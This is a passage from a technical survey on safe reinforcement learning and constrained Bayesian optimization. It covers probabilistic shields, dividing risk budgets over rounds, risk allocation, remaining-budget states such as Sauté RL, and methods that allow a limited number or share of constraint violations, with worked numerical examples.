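Hashimoto and colleagues collect the certification data in separate runs, with fresh starts, under a policy that does not depend on the data used to grow the set. The learner never trains on these runs. The policy cannot use the current shield, because that shield comes from earlier growing data. It could use the shield for the safe seed, but the runs would then mostly stay in the seed, and the agent would have to rely on the linear model for the rest of the proposed set. The theorem does not limit violations during these runs.

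The rule may be stricter than necessary. Once the data used to grow the set are complete, the current shield is fixed, and new runs under it still have random outcomes that did not influence the choice of set.

### From a set to a shield

An accepted set is used as a shield around an ordinary learner. For N = 1, the shield permits an action a in state s if ℓ₀(s, a) ≥ 1 − α. When the learner proposes any other action, the shield replaces it with a permitted one, for example the one the learner expects to bring the most reward. If the agent leaves Ω anyway, the run ends or restarts.

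For larger N, the permitted actions differ from stage to stage, and each permission assumes that the agent acts well in the remaining steps. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show with an example why the agent cannot combine them freely. The agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it chooses between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 10%. At the third, a 10% chance of failure is unavoidable. If the tolerance is 20%, the agent can take either risky action but not both, because the total probability of failure is 1 − 0.9² = 19% with one and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% with two.

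One solution is to fix the continuation. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest taking the action with the highest ℓ_j at each stage. Another is to track the remaining tolerance, as the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that looks a fixed number of steps ahead but ignores the risk already taken, to keep the computation manageable. The agent can reach a state where no action meets the threshold, and the shield then permits only actions nearly as safe as the safest one available.

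Heck and colleagues prove that, for tolerances strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general keep every policy within the tolerance and also leave every acceptable policy unchanged, even if it has access to the full history. In the example they use, the agent enters a left or a right room with equal probability, each room has one fatal action, and the tolerance is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, whichever room it is. A shield that leaves all such policies unchanged must therefore permit the fatal action in both rooms, and an agent that always takes it is certain to fail.

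The two rooms also show why such a shield should not grow during an episode. In the left room, the shield could permit the fatal action because it has not yet permitted the one in the right room. If chance had sent the agent to the right room, the shield could have done the same there. Each addition is safe by itself, but an agent that takes the fatal action in whichever room it enters always fails. Heck and colleagues therefore extend their shield only between episodes, after checking the worst policy that the new permissions would allow. This shield blocks a risky action the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it in the next episode. The check requires a known model, and the shield may need many recorded choices before it permits much.

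### After the N steps

An N-step certificate guarantees nothing about step N + 1. If the agent is still in Ω after N steps, the certificate applies again for the next N, so the agent stays in Ω through k such blocks with probability at least (1 − α)^k. For the room, where each block lasts 50 minutes, this bound is 82% over ten blocks, or a little more than eight hours.

The guarantee is weaker if the agent recalculates at every step and uses only the first-stage actions, as Hashimoto and colleagues do when they apply their shield for N > 1. Each permitted action then keeps the agent in Ω for the next step with probability at least 1 − α, but the agent never follows one plan for all N steps. The probability of staying in Ω for k steps is therefore only guaranteed to be at least (1 − α)^k.

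Gao and colleagues prove that an agent can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains a core where, from every state, some action keeps the agent in the core with probability one. The room has no such core because a large enough disturbance can occur at any moment, so the temperature will eventually leave the range. In another of their examples, a robot moves among obstacles on a 4 by 4 grid and drifts sideways in 20% of its forward moves. There is one cell the robot can't leave once it enters, and from every state in the computed set, the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9.

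*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) turns this result into a method. The method first computes a core inside the safe states, then uses sampled disturbances to certify that, with high enough probability, the system will reach the core within a finite time and without a violation.

### A car in a valley

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a version of MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to reach the top of a hill. A violation occurs when the car goes too far to either side or exceeds a speed limit. They used two learners: DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and SARSA, a related algorithm that they used with a linear model. They trained each one 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

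| Learner | Shield | Runs with no violation in 4,000 steps | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | 9 | 23 |
| | Yes | 30 | 28 |
| SARSA | No | 9 | 23 |
| | Yes | 30 | 20 |

The effect on safety is large, although with 30 violation-free runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. The changes in how often the car reached the goal are small enough that they could be due to chance. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield made SARSA too cautious near the edge of the set, where the car needs to build up speed.

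The procedure they ran differs from the one the theorem covers. They describe the repeated updates as a practical template unless separate certification supports them, and they do not report N, α or the amount of certification data for the experiment. They also set the margin width with a tuning parameter instead of deriving it from δ. If the shield used N = 1, guaranteeing a 90% chance of staying in the set for 4,000 steps would require an α of about 0.000026.

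Position and speed are continuous, so the agent evaluates its bounds at 6,000 grid points. A second theorem justifies this if the agent subtracts another margin at each stage. This margin is the number of features times their Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from a state to the grid. With the experiment's 108 features, scaled as the theorem requires, the margin is about 10. Since a probability is at most 1, every lower bound would be negative and no state would be certified. The shield did certify states, so the program must have used a smaller margin.

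The linear model cannot be exact here either. The car's motion is deterministic, so as its position changes, the probability that it lands in a given region jumps between 0 and 1, but a linear model with the experiment's smooth features can represent only gradual changes. The deterministic motion also means the test includes none of the random outcomes that α is meant to limit.

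## Dividing the budget over steps, episodes and expansion rounds

Each time Hashimoto and colleagues' agent accepts a new set, it risks accepting a wrong one. Each episode with random motion also adds a chance of a violation. Designers who want to limit these risks over the whole of learning have to divide the limit among *rounds*, which can be steps, episodes or expansion steps.

### A bound on the whole run

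Suppose that before each round k the agent sets a tolerance α_k and picks a policy that has a certificate. The certificate is right if, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of a violation in round k is at most α_k. If the tolerances never add up to more than α, and all the certificates are right with probability at least 1 − δ, then

P(a violation in any round) ≤ δ + α.

To prove this, let V_k be the event that round k contains a violation, and G_k the event that its certificate is right. The past settles whether G_k holds before the round starts, although the agent cannot see the answer. Whenever G_k holds, the chance of V_k given the past is at most α_k. Averaging over all possible pasts gives

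P(V_k and G_k) ≤ E[α_k].

If a run contains a violation, then either some certificate was wrong or the violation happened in a round whose certificate was right. By Boole's inequality,

P(a violation in any round) ≤ P(some certificate is wrong) + E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ + α.

The rounds do not have to be independent, and the agent can choose each tolerance based on earlier rounds without knowing how many rounds there will be. If every move ends where the agent intended, as in SafeOpt, α can be zero, which leaves only δ. Conversely, δ is zero if engineers know all the transition probabilities.

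*SGM* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a program that repeatedly modifies itself. Certificates that are valid given the past, together with error shares with a finite sum, limit the chance that the program ever adopts a change that is not an improvement.

### What the agent must settle before a round

The agent has to fix α_k and its policy before round k begins. The policy may react to events during the round, as long as the certificate covers those reactions.

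In the proof, every round k uses up α_k of the total tolerance, even if no violation occurs. Suppose a rover has a total tolerance of 5% and returns undamaged from a trip with a 5% risk. If its operators conclude that the trip used up none of the tolerance, they will send it out again at the same risk. Over 20 such trips, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The agent may, however, keep any tolerance that its chosen policy does not use. If it has set aside 1% for a round but the policy has a certified risk of only 0.4%, it can save the other 0.6% for later, because the 0.4% bound is known before the round starts.

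The certificate must also account for what the agent has already seen. Suppose crossing a slope causes an accident in 5% of cases overall, but in 10% on icy days and never on dry ones. A rover that met ice this morning cannot rely on the 5% figure. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) explains that a statistical test must likewise be valid given earlier results if its permitted error depends on them.

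The past includes the state in which the round begins. If nobody resets the agent between rounds, it starts each round where the last one ended, so a certificate for its usual starting state may not apply. Test runs on the real machine also count as rounds.

### 5% over 20 rounds

Suppose an agent computes 20 certificates, each with a 95% chance of being right. Boole's inequality then bounds the chance that at least one is wrong by 20 × 5% = 100%, which is no guarantee. The chance is 64% if the errors are independent and 100% in the worst case.

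To keep the total at 5%, the designers can give each of 20 rounds an equal share of 0.25%. But they have to know the maximum number of rounds in advance, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out for clinical trials that keep adding new treatments. If the agent is still exploring after round 20, it has no budget left.

Shares that keep falling avoid this problem. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares

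δ_k = 6δ/(π²k²)

add up to exactly δ, however many rounds there are. Srinivas and colleagues use this division in their formula for β, which is where the factor π²t²/6 comes from. Statisticians call the general method *alpha-spending*, and Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, study shares that fall as other powers of k.

For normally distributed noise, the chance of error is at most e^(−β²/2), so a share of δ_k requires β = √(2 ln(1/δ_k)). If a single round gets the full 5%, β is 2.45. The table shows what happens when the designers divide the 5% over many rounds.

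| Round | Equal share of 20 | β | Falling share | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 3.46 | 3.04% | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 3.46 | 0.34% | 3.37 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 3.46 | 0.19% | 3.54 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.46 | 0.030% | 4.02 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 3.46 | 0.0076% | 4.36 |
| 1,000 | none | – | 0.000003% | 5.88 |

Splitting the certificate error equally among the rounds widens the intervals by about 40%, from 2.45 to 3.46 standard deviations. Doubling the number of independent readings would offset this, because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If the shares fall from round to round instead, the intervals in round 1,000 are only 2.4 times as wide as those for a single round.

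Dividing a tolerance for real accidents is much more restrictive. If 20 rounds share a 5% tolerance equally, each gets 0.25%, and taking more readings cannot increase that share. Suppose a rover has a 5% chance of sliding into a ditch on each icy square it crosses. The undivided tolerance would let it cross one icy square in one of its 20 rounds. With equal shares it could never cross any, nor could it with the falling shares, because even the first of those is only 3.04%.

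Multiplying the rounds' probabilities of no violation, instead of adding their tolerances, barely increases the tolerance each round can have. If the tolerances are fixed in advance and the certificates are right, the chance of no violation is at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, so with a total budget of 5%, 20 equal rounds could each have a tolerance of 0.256% instead of 0.25%.

Designers with a single overall limit of 5% should therefore give most of it to α. If they divide δ equally over 20 certificates, moving from δ = α = 2.5% to δ = 1% and α = 4% widens the intervals by only 7% but increases the tolerance for real accidents by 60%.

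Part of the budget for certificate error is wasted on testing sets that are safe, because accepting such a set is never an error. Tian and Ramdas developed procedures that use earlier test results to deduct less from the budget for tests of sets that are probably safe. The error allowed for each test then depends on earlier results, so each test must again be valid given those results.

### One bound for all rounds

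When an agent keeps averaging readings of the same state, its estimates in rounds 20 and 21 use almost the same data. If one round's confidence interval contains the true value, the other's probably does too. Adding up a separate chance of error for every round therefore overstates the chance that at least one interval is wrong.

Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct bounds that hold in all rounds simultaneously. One of their methods divides time into periods that grow by a constant factor. If each period is twice as long as the last, the first contains reading 1, the second readings 2 and 3, and the tenth readings 512 to 1,023. They bound the accumulated error in each period with a single straight line, and apply Boole's inequality over the periods instead of the rounds.

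The 1,000th reading now belongs to period 10, so with the same falling shares as before it gets a share of 0.030% instead of 0.000003%, and the multiplier β drops from 5.88 to 4.02. Using one straight line for the whole period adds at most 1.5% to β, so the intervals are still about 30% narrower than with a separate share for every reading.

The advantage appears only when there are many rounds. At the last of 20 readings, this method needs a β of about 3.7, while equal shares need only 3.46. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that, in general, a bound that is tighter later must be looser early on because the total chance of error is fixed. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) adds that bounds with the best possible long-run rate are mostly of theoretical interest, since they tend to be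 looser for the amounts of data available in practice.

The intervals of Chowdhury and Gopalan and of Murali and colleagues hold in all rounds at once, so an agent that uses them doesn't have to divide δ over the rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues' agent must divide it because it tests each new set on fresh data.

Bounds of this kind do not help with α. An average of old readings is still useful in the next round, but a rover risks sliding each time it crosses the ice, no matter how many crossings it has survived.

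### Taking risks where they gain most

When little real risk is allowed, spreading it evenly is usually a poor use of it. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain this with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corners and keeps a wide margin elsewhere. Ono and Williams call this *risk allocation*.

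Let ε_t be the share of the risk budget α given to step t, with ε₁ + … + ε_T ≤ α. Once the shares are fixed, each one determines a safety margin, and finding the best path outside all the margins is a deterministic planning problem. The hard part is choosing the shares, for which Ono and Williams use an algorithm called *iterative risk allocation*.

1. Start with equal shares.
2. Find the best path that keeps outside the margins.
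3. At every step where the path stays clear of the margin, the true risk p_t is below ε_t. Reduce the share to aε_t + (1 − a)p_t, where a is a setting between 0 and 1.
4. Divide the risk this frees equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
5. Repeat until the result stops improving.

Suppose an underwater vehicle is allowed a 5% probability of hitting the seafloor over 20 steps, and the error in its depth at each step has a standard deviation of 10 metres. Equal shares of 0.25% require a margin of 28 metres at every step. The planned path touches the margin at only two steps, on top of an underwater mountain, and has almost no risk at the other 18. With a = 0.3, the shares of those 18 steps fall to 0.075% each, which frees 3.15% to be split equally between the two steps on the mountain. Their shares rise to 1.825% each, and their margins shrink to 21 metres.

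An iteration cannot make the result worse. Step 3 widens only margins that the path doesn't touch, so the old path remains allowed, and step 4 only adds to the choice of paths. But the algorithm may stop before it finds the best division.

In 2008, Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle with real seafloor data and the same limit of 5% over 20 steps. The goal was to stay as close to the seafloor as possible to make more detailed maps. The planned path had an average altitude of 55.2, compared with 99.3 for an older method that converts the limit into a limit for each step very cautiously. The vehicle hit the seafloor in 3.7% of simulated runs with the new method and in fewer than 0.001% with the old one. A third method, which plans with random samples of the disturbance, reached 51.1, but its failure rate of 8.5% exceeded the limit. It also took eight minutes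 to plan a journey of 100 seconds, while the new method took four seconds.

The older method was so cautious that this test doesn't isolate the benefit of unequal shares. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with iterative risk allocation more directly, using a 3% limit on the probability of failure. The true failure probability came very close to the limit with iterative allocation but stayed far below it with equal shares, which left most of the permitted risk unused.

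*Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second 2008 paper by Ono and Williams, showed that finding the best shares is a convex problem if the dynamics are linear, the disturbances are normally distributed, the cost is convex and the total tolerance is at most 50%. A search then can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. On 237 random problems with a 5% limit, their algorithm used 3.78% on average. Some of the remainder is unavoidable with Boole's inequality, because it counts a run once for each step at which the run breaks the constraint.

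*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) compares dividing the risk budget to dividing any other limited resource. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) later uses the algorithm for a controller built from recorded data, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) continues this line of research.

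Dividing the budget is harder for an agent that is still growing its safe set. In Ono and Williams's problem, the seafloor and the vehicle's dynamics are known, so a planner can calculate before the mission where taking risk gains most. A rover that spends its whole tolerance on one icy crossing in round 3 may find a much better reason to cross ice in round 12, with no tolerance left. Because the bound applies to the whole run, the agent can divide its remaining tolerance again before every round, but it can only guess what later rounds will offer.

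### A tolerance that starts afresh in every episode

A failure tolerance and the slack of Chow and colleagues both reset to their full values at the start of each episode, so failures add up over training. With Huh and Yang's tolerance of 0.2, an average of 20 in every 100 episodes may fail.

A limit on the chance of violation over all of training becomes very strict when divided over many episodes. If training lasts 1,000 episodes and the designers accept a 5% total chance of violation, an equal split allows each episode a risk of only 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

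Testing alone can hardly establish such a low risk. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in at most one episode in 20,000, the designers would need about 60,000 trial episodes without a failure, which is sixty times as long as the training. A policy with exactly the permitted risk would fail three times on average in that many episodes.

The number of trials is far higher still if the agent changes its policy after each episode. Each of the 1,000 policies then needs its own test, and the chance of a wrong certificate also adds up across the tests. If the designers also divide a δ of 5% equally among the tests, each test takes about 198,000 trials without a failure, and all 1,000 tests together take nearly 200 million.

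So to show that an agent meets a small tolerance per episode, the designers need something other than failure counts, such as a model of the motion or a bound on how fast g can change. They can also reduce the number of risky episodes. An agent that runs a policy with no risk of violation in 990 of its 1,000 episodes can take a 0.5% risk of violation in each of the other ten.

### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

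If the budget limits the cost of an episode, the agent can subtract what it has actually spent. Let Δ be the highest total cost permitted in any single episode, unlike d, which limits only the average. The remaining budget z starts at Δ and falls with every cost:

z₁ = Δ and z_{t+1} = z_t − c(s_t, a_t).

The agent stays within the limit as long as z never becomes negative. Here, a step that turns out well uses none of the budget, because the limit applies to damage that occurs and not to the chance of damage. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also tracks a remaining budget, but that budget is a probability, so the agent uses some of it whenever it takes a risk.

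#### Why the agent has to remember what it has spent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study the case where each step causes either one unit of damage or none. They prove with a small example that a policy based on the ordinary state alone can be far from the best. The agent has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode.

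The best policy is to go left Δ times and then right. An agent that does not know how many times it has gone left cannot follow this policy. If it goes left with any probability above zero, a long series of left moves can take it over the budget, so it must always go right and earn nothing. With z in the state, the agent can go left while z is positive and right when z reaches zero. Castellano and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to remember anything about the past other than z.

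They also use the example to compare Δ with a limit on expected cost. With d = 5, the best policy that ignores the past goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It causes five units of damage on average, but none in 17% of episodes and more than five in 33%. With a fixed budget of Δ = 5, the agent causes exactly five units in every episode.

#### The least budget that is enough

How much budget does the agent need to act safely from a given state? Castellano and colleagues define k*(s, a) as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain of finishing the episode within the limit. It satisfies

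k*(s, a) = the maximum over possible next states s′ of [damage(s, a, s′) + the minimum over a′ of k*(s′, a′)],

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum allows for the worst outcome of the move, and the minimum assumes that the agent then acts as safely as possible.

Suppose a rover's only way home from square C crosses gravel to B and then more gravel to the base. Each stretch of gravel may damage a wheel. The rover needs a budget of 1 at B and 2 at C, so it must stay out of C once its remaining budget is 1. If engineers clear a path from C to the base, the budget needed at C falls to zero.

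The safe set therefore consists of pairs of a state and a remaining budget. For any state, a larger budget allows at least as many actions. As damage accumulates during an episode, the set of states open to the agent can only become smaller, whereas SafeOpt's certified set never shrinks.

To compute k*, the agent needs to know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Castellano and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ. Sampling each state-action pair N times then reveals all the outcomes with probability at least 1 − δ if

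N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof is another use of Boole's inequality, this time over all the outcomes that the agent might miss. For a map with 100 squares and four actions, with μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is 1,429, or about 570,000 samples for all 400 pairs.

The damage budget does not cover these samples. The agent must be able to try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, so it needs a simulator or some other way of sampling outcomes without harm. Castellano and colleagues show how an agent can act within a budget once it knows the possible outcomes, but it would need another method to discover them safely.

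#### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to continuous states and costs of any size. It adds z to the state and gives the agent a large penalty n at every step where z is negative. An ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the problem without treating the constraint separately. If future costs are discounted by γ, the update becomes z_{t+1} = (z_t − c(s_t, a_t))/γ, where dividing by γ keeps the rule the same at every step.

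With an infinite penalty n, an optimal policy with a finite cost stays within Δ with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal cost for a finite n approaches this infinite-penalty optimum as n grows. In practice, however, a very high penalty makes learning unstable. In a test on a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some reappeared when n was 10,000 or 100,000.

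Sootla and colleagues added z to three standard algorithms and trained each with five random seeds to swing up a pendulum, with a budget of 30. None of the policies went over the budget in 100 test episodes, whereas methods that limit only the average cost sometimes did. This result supports the method but doesn't show that the probability of an overrun is zero, since 100 episodes without one are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

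On the double pendulum, the methods with an average limit learned to be careful from some starting positions and careless from others. Sauté RL prevented this because its limit applies to every episode. When Sootla and colleagues removed z but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. On a harder navigation task, Sauté RL still went over the budget in a few episodes and was so cautious in a few others that it did poorly.

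Because Δ is only the starting value of z, one policy can work for several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. The policy then stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 without further training.

All these results concern trained policies. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not address violations during training. The agent learns what a negative z means by exceeding its budget, often many times. SOOPER also tracks the cost so far, but it can fall back on a safe prior policy from the first episode.

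### Raising the budget during training

Later in 2022, the same group tried to reduce violations during training by changing the budget on a schedule, a method they call Simmer (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*). The agent starts with a small budget, which rises in stages to the intended level. They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets caused smaller bursts of cost early in training.

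A fixed schedule cannot react when the agent does badly, so two versions, *PI Simmer* and *Q Simmer*, adjust the budget during training. PI Simmer uses a standard tool from control engineering. After each stage of training, it compares the observed cost with a planned budget and corrects the next budget based on the current difference and the sum of recent differences. Q Simmer uses Q-learning to decide whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. Its reward is highest for lowering the budget after an overrun and for raising it when costs are well below the limit.

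On the pendulum, far fewer training episodes broke the constraint with either version than with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it had an advantage because the designers had already chosen when the planned budget should rise. Neither version prevented a burst of violations at the start.

Sootla and colleagues also tested a simple schedule on six navigation tasks, raising the average budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, and compared it with the same algorithm at a constant budget of 25. On PointGoal, the average cost per 1,000 steps over the whole of training was 17.7 with the schedule and 25.1 without it. The four budgets average 17.5, so 17.7 is about what one would expect from an agent that meets each budget in turn. The schedule lowered the final reward slightly on PointGoal, from 26.2 to 25.2, and more on CarGoal, a similar task with a different robot, from 27.5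 to 24.0. It also requires more training, since the agent effectively learns a series of policies.

Simmer has no guarantee of safety. Its budgets depend only on past episodes, as the bound on the whole run requires, but nothing certifies that the next policy will stay within its budget. The budgets also rise over time and start afresh in every episode, so their sum grows without limit as training continues. A designer who wants to limit the total chance of a violation would have to make the budgets shrink eventually, or stop the agent from taking risks once the total is used up.

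## Methods that accept a set number or share of violations

Some damage is cheap to repair. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company that tunes a drilling machine. A few settings may break the drill bit, but the company gains if it finds a setting that drills faster. Methods for such cases allow violations but limit their number, total size or share over the whole of learning. Most are for an agent that can try any setting directly, so a "state" is a choice of settings, as it was for SafeOpt.

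### What a violation can buy

In the row of five cells, an agent that relies on the Lipschitz constant can never certify cell 4, although g is 0.3 there. An agent that may commit one violation can try cell 4 and find that it is safe, without using up its one permitted violation. If an unsafe cell lies beyond cell 4, followed by a long safe stretch, a single trial in that stretch can give the agent a second seed that certified growth could never have reached.

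A trial that ends in a violation can also show that nearby states are unsafe. If h is 0, L is 0.5 and g turns out to be −1.2 in some state, every state less than 2.4 away from it is unsafe too.

An agent that is allowed a set number of violations can usually try more uncertified states than that number. If one in five of the states it tries is unsafe, an agent allowed five violations reaches its fifth after 25 trials on average.

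### A fixed number of failures

Marco and colleagues allow at most m failures in T trials. Their agent doesn't need a safe seed. Before each trial, it sets the probability p_t with which the next setting should be safe, based on how many failures and trials it has left.

The adjustment uses a number q_t with p_t = Φ(q_t), where Φ(q) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below q. A required probability of 50% corresponds to q = 0, 99% to q = 2.33 and 1% to q = −2.33. After each trial, the agent computes

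q_{t+1} = q_t + (2.33 − q_t) V_t/m_t − (2.33 + q_t) m_t/(2n_t).

V_t is 1 if the trial was a violation and 0 otherwise, m_t is the number of violations still allowed, and n_t is the number of trials left. The term with V_t makes the agent more cautious after a violation, especially when few more are allowed. The last term makes it bolder after every trial, especially when many violations are still allowed relative to the number of trials left.

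Suppose the required probability is 50% and 50 trials remain. If the last trial was safe and five more violations are allowed, the required probability falls to 45%. If the last trial was a violation and five more are allowed, it rises to 64%. If the last trial was a violation and only one more is allowed, it rises to almost 99%.

When the required probability of safety is above 50%, the agent considers only settings that meet it and picks the most promising. At 50% or below, it considers all settings and multiplies each one's promise by its probability of being safe. This lets the agent jump out of a safe region where few promising settings remain. Once the agent has used all its allowed failures, the required probability stays at 99%.

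The rule does not guarantee that the agent fails at most m times. If 50 trials remain when the last permitted failure occurs, and each has an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one more failure is 39%. The 99% is only an estimate from a Gaussian process.

Marco and colleagues tested the method on two standard mathematical functions, with ten failures allowed in 100 trials. They compared it with two methods that ignore how many failures remain, and stopped those after ten failures. On the six-dimensional function, the new method ended 0.09 from the best value on average over 50 runs, and the others ended 0.14 and 0.33 from it. The runs varied so much that the difference between 0.09 and 0.14 may be due to chance. On the ten-dimensional function, 28% of the new method's evaluations were safe, compared with 15% and 16% for the others. A run that used all 100 trials and stayed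 within ten failures would have had at least 90% safe evaluations, so the new method's runs must have ended early or exceeded ten failures.

In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with 15 failures allowed in 100 trials, the method found a better controller than the other two. This is a typical use, because someone has to reset the cart after each failure but nothing breaks.

### A limit on the total size of violations

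Counting violations treats a slight overshoot the same as one that wrecks the machine. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *VABO*, limit the total size of violations instead. They tuned a simulated vapour compression system, the kind used in air conditioners. The refrigerant leaving the compressor should stay below 331 kelvin. A small, brief excess does little harm, but a large one can damage the motor's insulation or raise the pressure beyond what the compressor can withstand.

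With g as minus the temperature and h as −331, a trial in state s costs

c(s) = max(0, h − g(s))².

One kelvin too much costs 1, and three kelvin cost 9. The sum over all T trials must not exceed a budget Δ. If z_t is what remains of Δ before trial t, the agent may try s only if

P(c(s) ≤ b_t z_t) ≥ 1 − ε_t.

Here b_t is the largest share of the remaining budget that one trial may use, and ε_t is a small probability of using more. Among the settings that pass, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected improvement, weighted by its probability of being safe.

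Because the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for g(s), the condition is the same as

μ(s) − k_t σ(s) ≥ h − √(b_t z_t), with Φ(k_t) = 1 − ε_t.

This is the rule that certifies a state by its own interval, but with a lower threshold. If Δ is 10 and b_t is 1, the agent may at first plan for an excess of up to 3.2 kelvin. After a violation of 2 kelvin, the remaining budget is 6 and the largest excess it may plan for falls to 2.4 kelvin.

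Xu and colleagues prove that the agent completes all T trials within the budget with probability at least (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T). They do this by multiplying each trial's conditional probability of staying within the budget. The bound assumes that the Gaussian process gives the right probabilities, so it can fail if the kernel is badly chosen.

In the simulation, the agent adjusted an expansion valve and two fans. With a budget of 10, it reduced power consumption by about 9% in 20 steps, compared with the most efficient setting known to be safe at the start. It improved much faster than a version of SafeOpt, and slightly faster than a method that did not limit violations and used more than ten times the budget.

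Doubling the budget to 20 brought little further benefit. Even with a budget of zero, the method found better settings sooner than the version of SafeOpt. Part of its advantage therefore came from exploring only where it expected to save power, rather than from allowing violations.

### Keeping the share of violations under a target

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of trials that are violations to a target ρ, without making any assumption about g. *Online conformal prediction* adjusts intervals as results come in, widening them after an error and narrowing them after a success, so that the share of errors stays close to a target whatever the data look like.

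The agent permits a state if it is in the seed or if μ(s) − βσ(s) ≥ h. SafeOpt's theorem computes β from the norm bound B, but here β depends on the agent's record. The agent keeps a number e_t, which rises after violations:

e_{t+1} = e_t + η(V_t − ρ′).

V_t is again 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe trial, η is the size of the adjustment, and ρ′ is an internal target slightly different from ρ. If e_t is between 0 and 1, the agent chooses β so that a normal variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability e_t. If e_t is 0 or less, β is 0, and the agent permits every state whose estimated value is at least h. If e_t is 1 or more, β is infinite, and the agent permits only the seed.

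#### Where the internal target comes from

Adding the updates over T trials gives

(V₁ + … + V_T)/T = ρ′ + (e_{T+1} − e₁)/(ηT).

To limit the share of violations, it is therefore enough to limit e_{T+1}. A violation can occur only while e_t is below 1, because otherwise the agent stays in the seed. It raises e_t by η(1 − ρ′), so e can never reach more than 1 + η(1 − ρ′). Putting this value into the equation and setting the right side equal to ρ gives

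ρ′ = (Tρ − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η)/(T − 1).

Zhang and colleagues state the result for every target ρ above zero, but the argument holds only if ρ′ is positive, because otherwise e_t would not fall while the agent is in the seed. This requires Tρ > 1 + (1 − e₁)/η, which rules out very short runs with a strict target. With ten trials and a target of 5%, for example, a single violation exceeds the target, and the first trial may be one.

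#### Ten trials with one violation

Suppose T is 10, ρ is 0.3, η is 1 and e₁ is 0.5. Then ρ′ is 1/6, so each safe trial lowers e by 1/6 and each violation raises it by 5/6.

| Trial | e before the trial | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | safe |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | safe |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.21 | violation |
| 4 | 1.00 | infinite | safe, in the seed |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.38 | safe |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.97 | safe |
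| 7 | 0.50 | 0.67 | safe |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.43 | safe |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | safe |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0 | safe |

The violation sends the agent back to the seed for one trial. The permitted set then widens again as β falls, and after five safe trials β is back to 0.21. If trial 5 had also ended in a violation, e would have risen to 1.67, and the agent would have spent the other five trials in the seed.

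The limit applies to the whole run, so the share of violations can exceed the target partway through. In the table, it is 33% after the third trial. Violations can also come in clusters, because e has no lower limit and can fall far below zero during a long safe period. With T = 50, ρ = 0.3, η = 2 and e₁ = 0, an agent could have 30 safe trials and then commit 13 violations in a row without breaking the guarantee. β would stay at zero for the first 12 of them. The Gaussian process would normally learn from the violations much earlier, but the theorem does not depend on this.

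The guarantee would hold even if the intervals were completely wrong, because it comes from the agent's retreat to the seed. A good model lets the agent spend less time there.

#### Noisy readings and results

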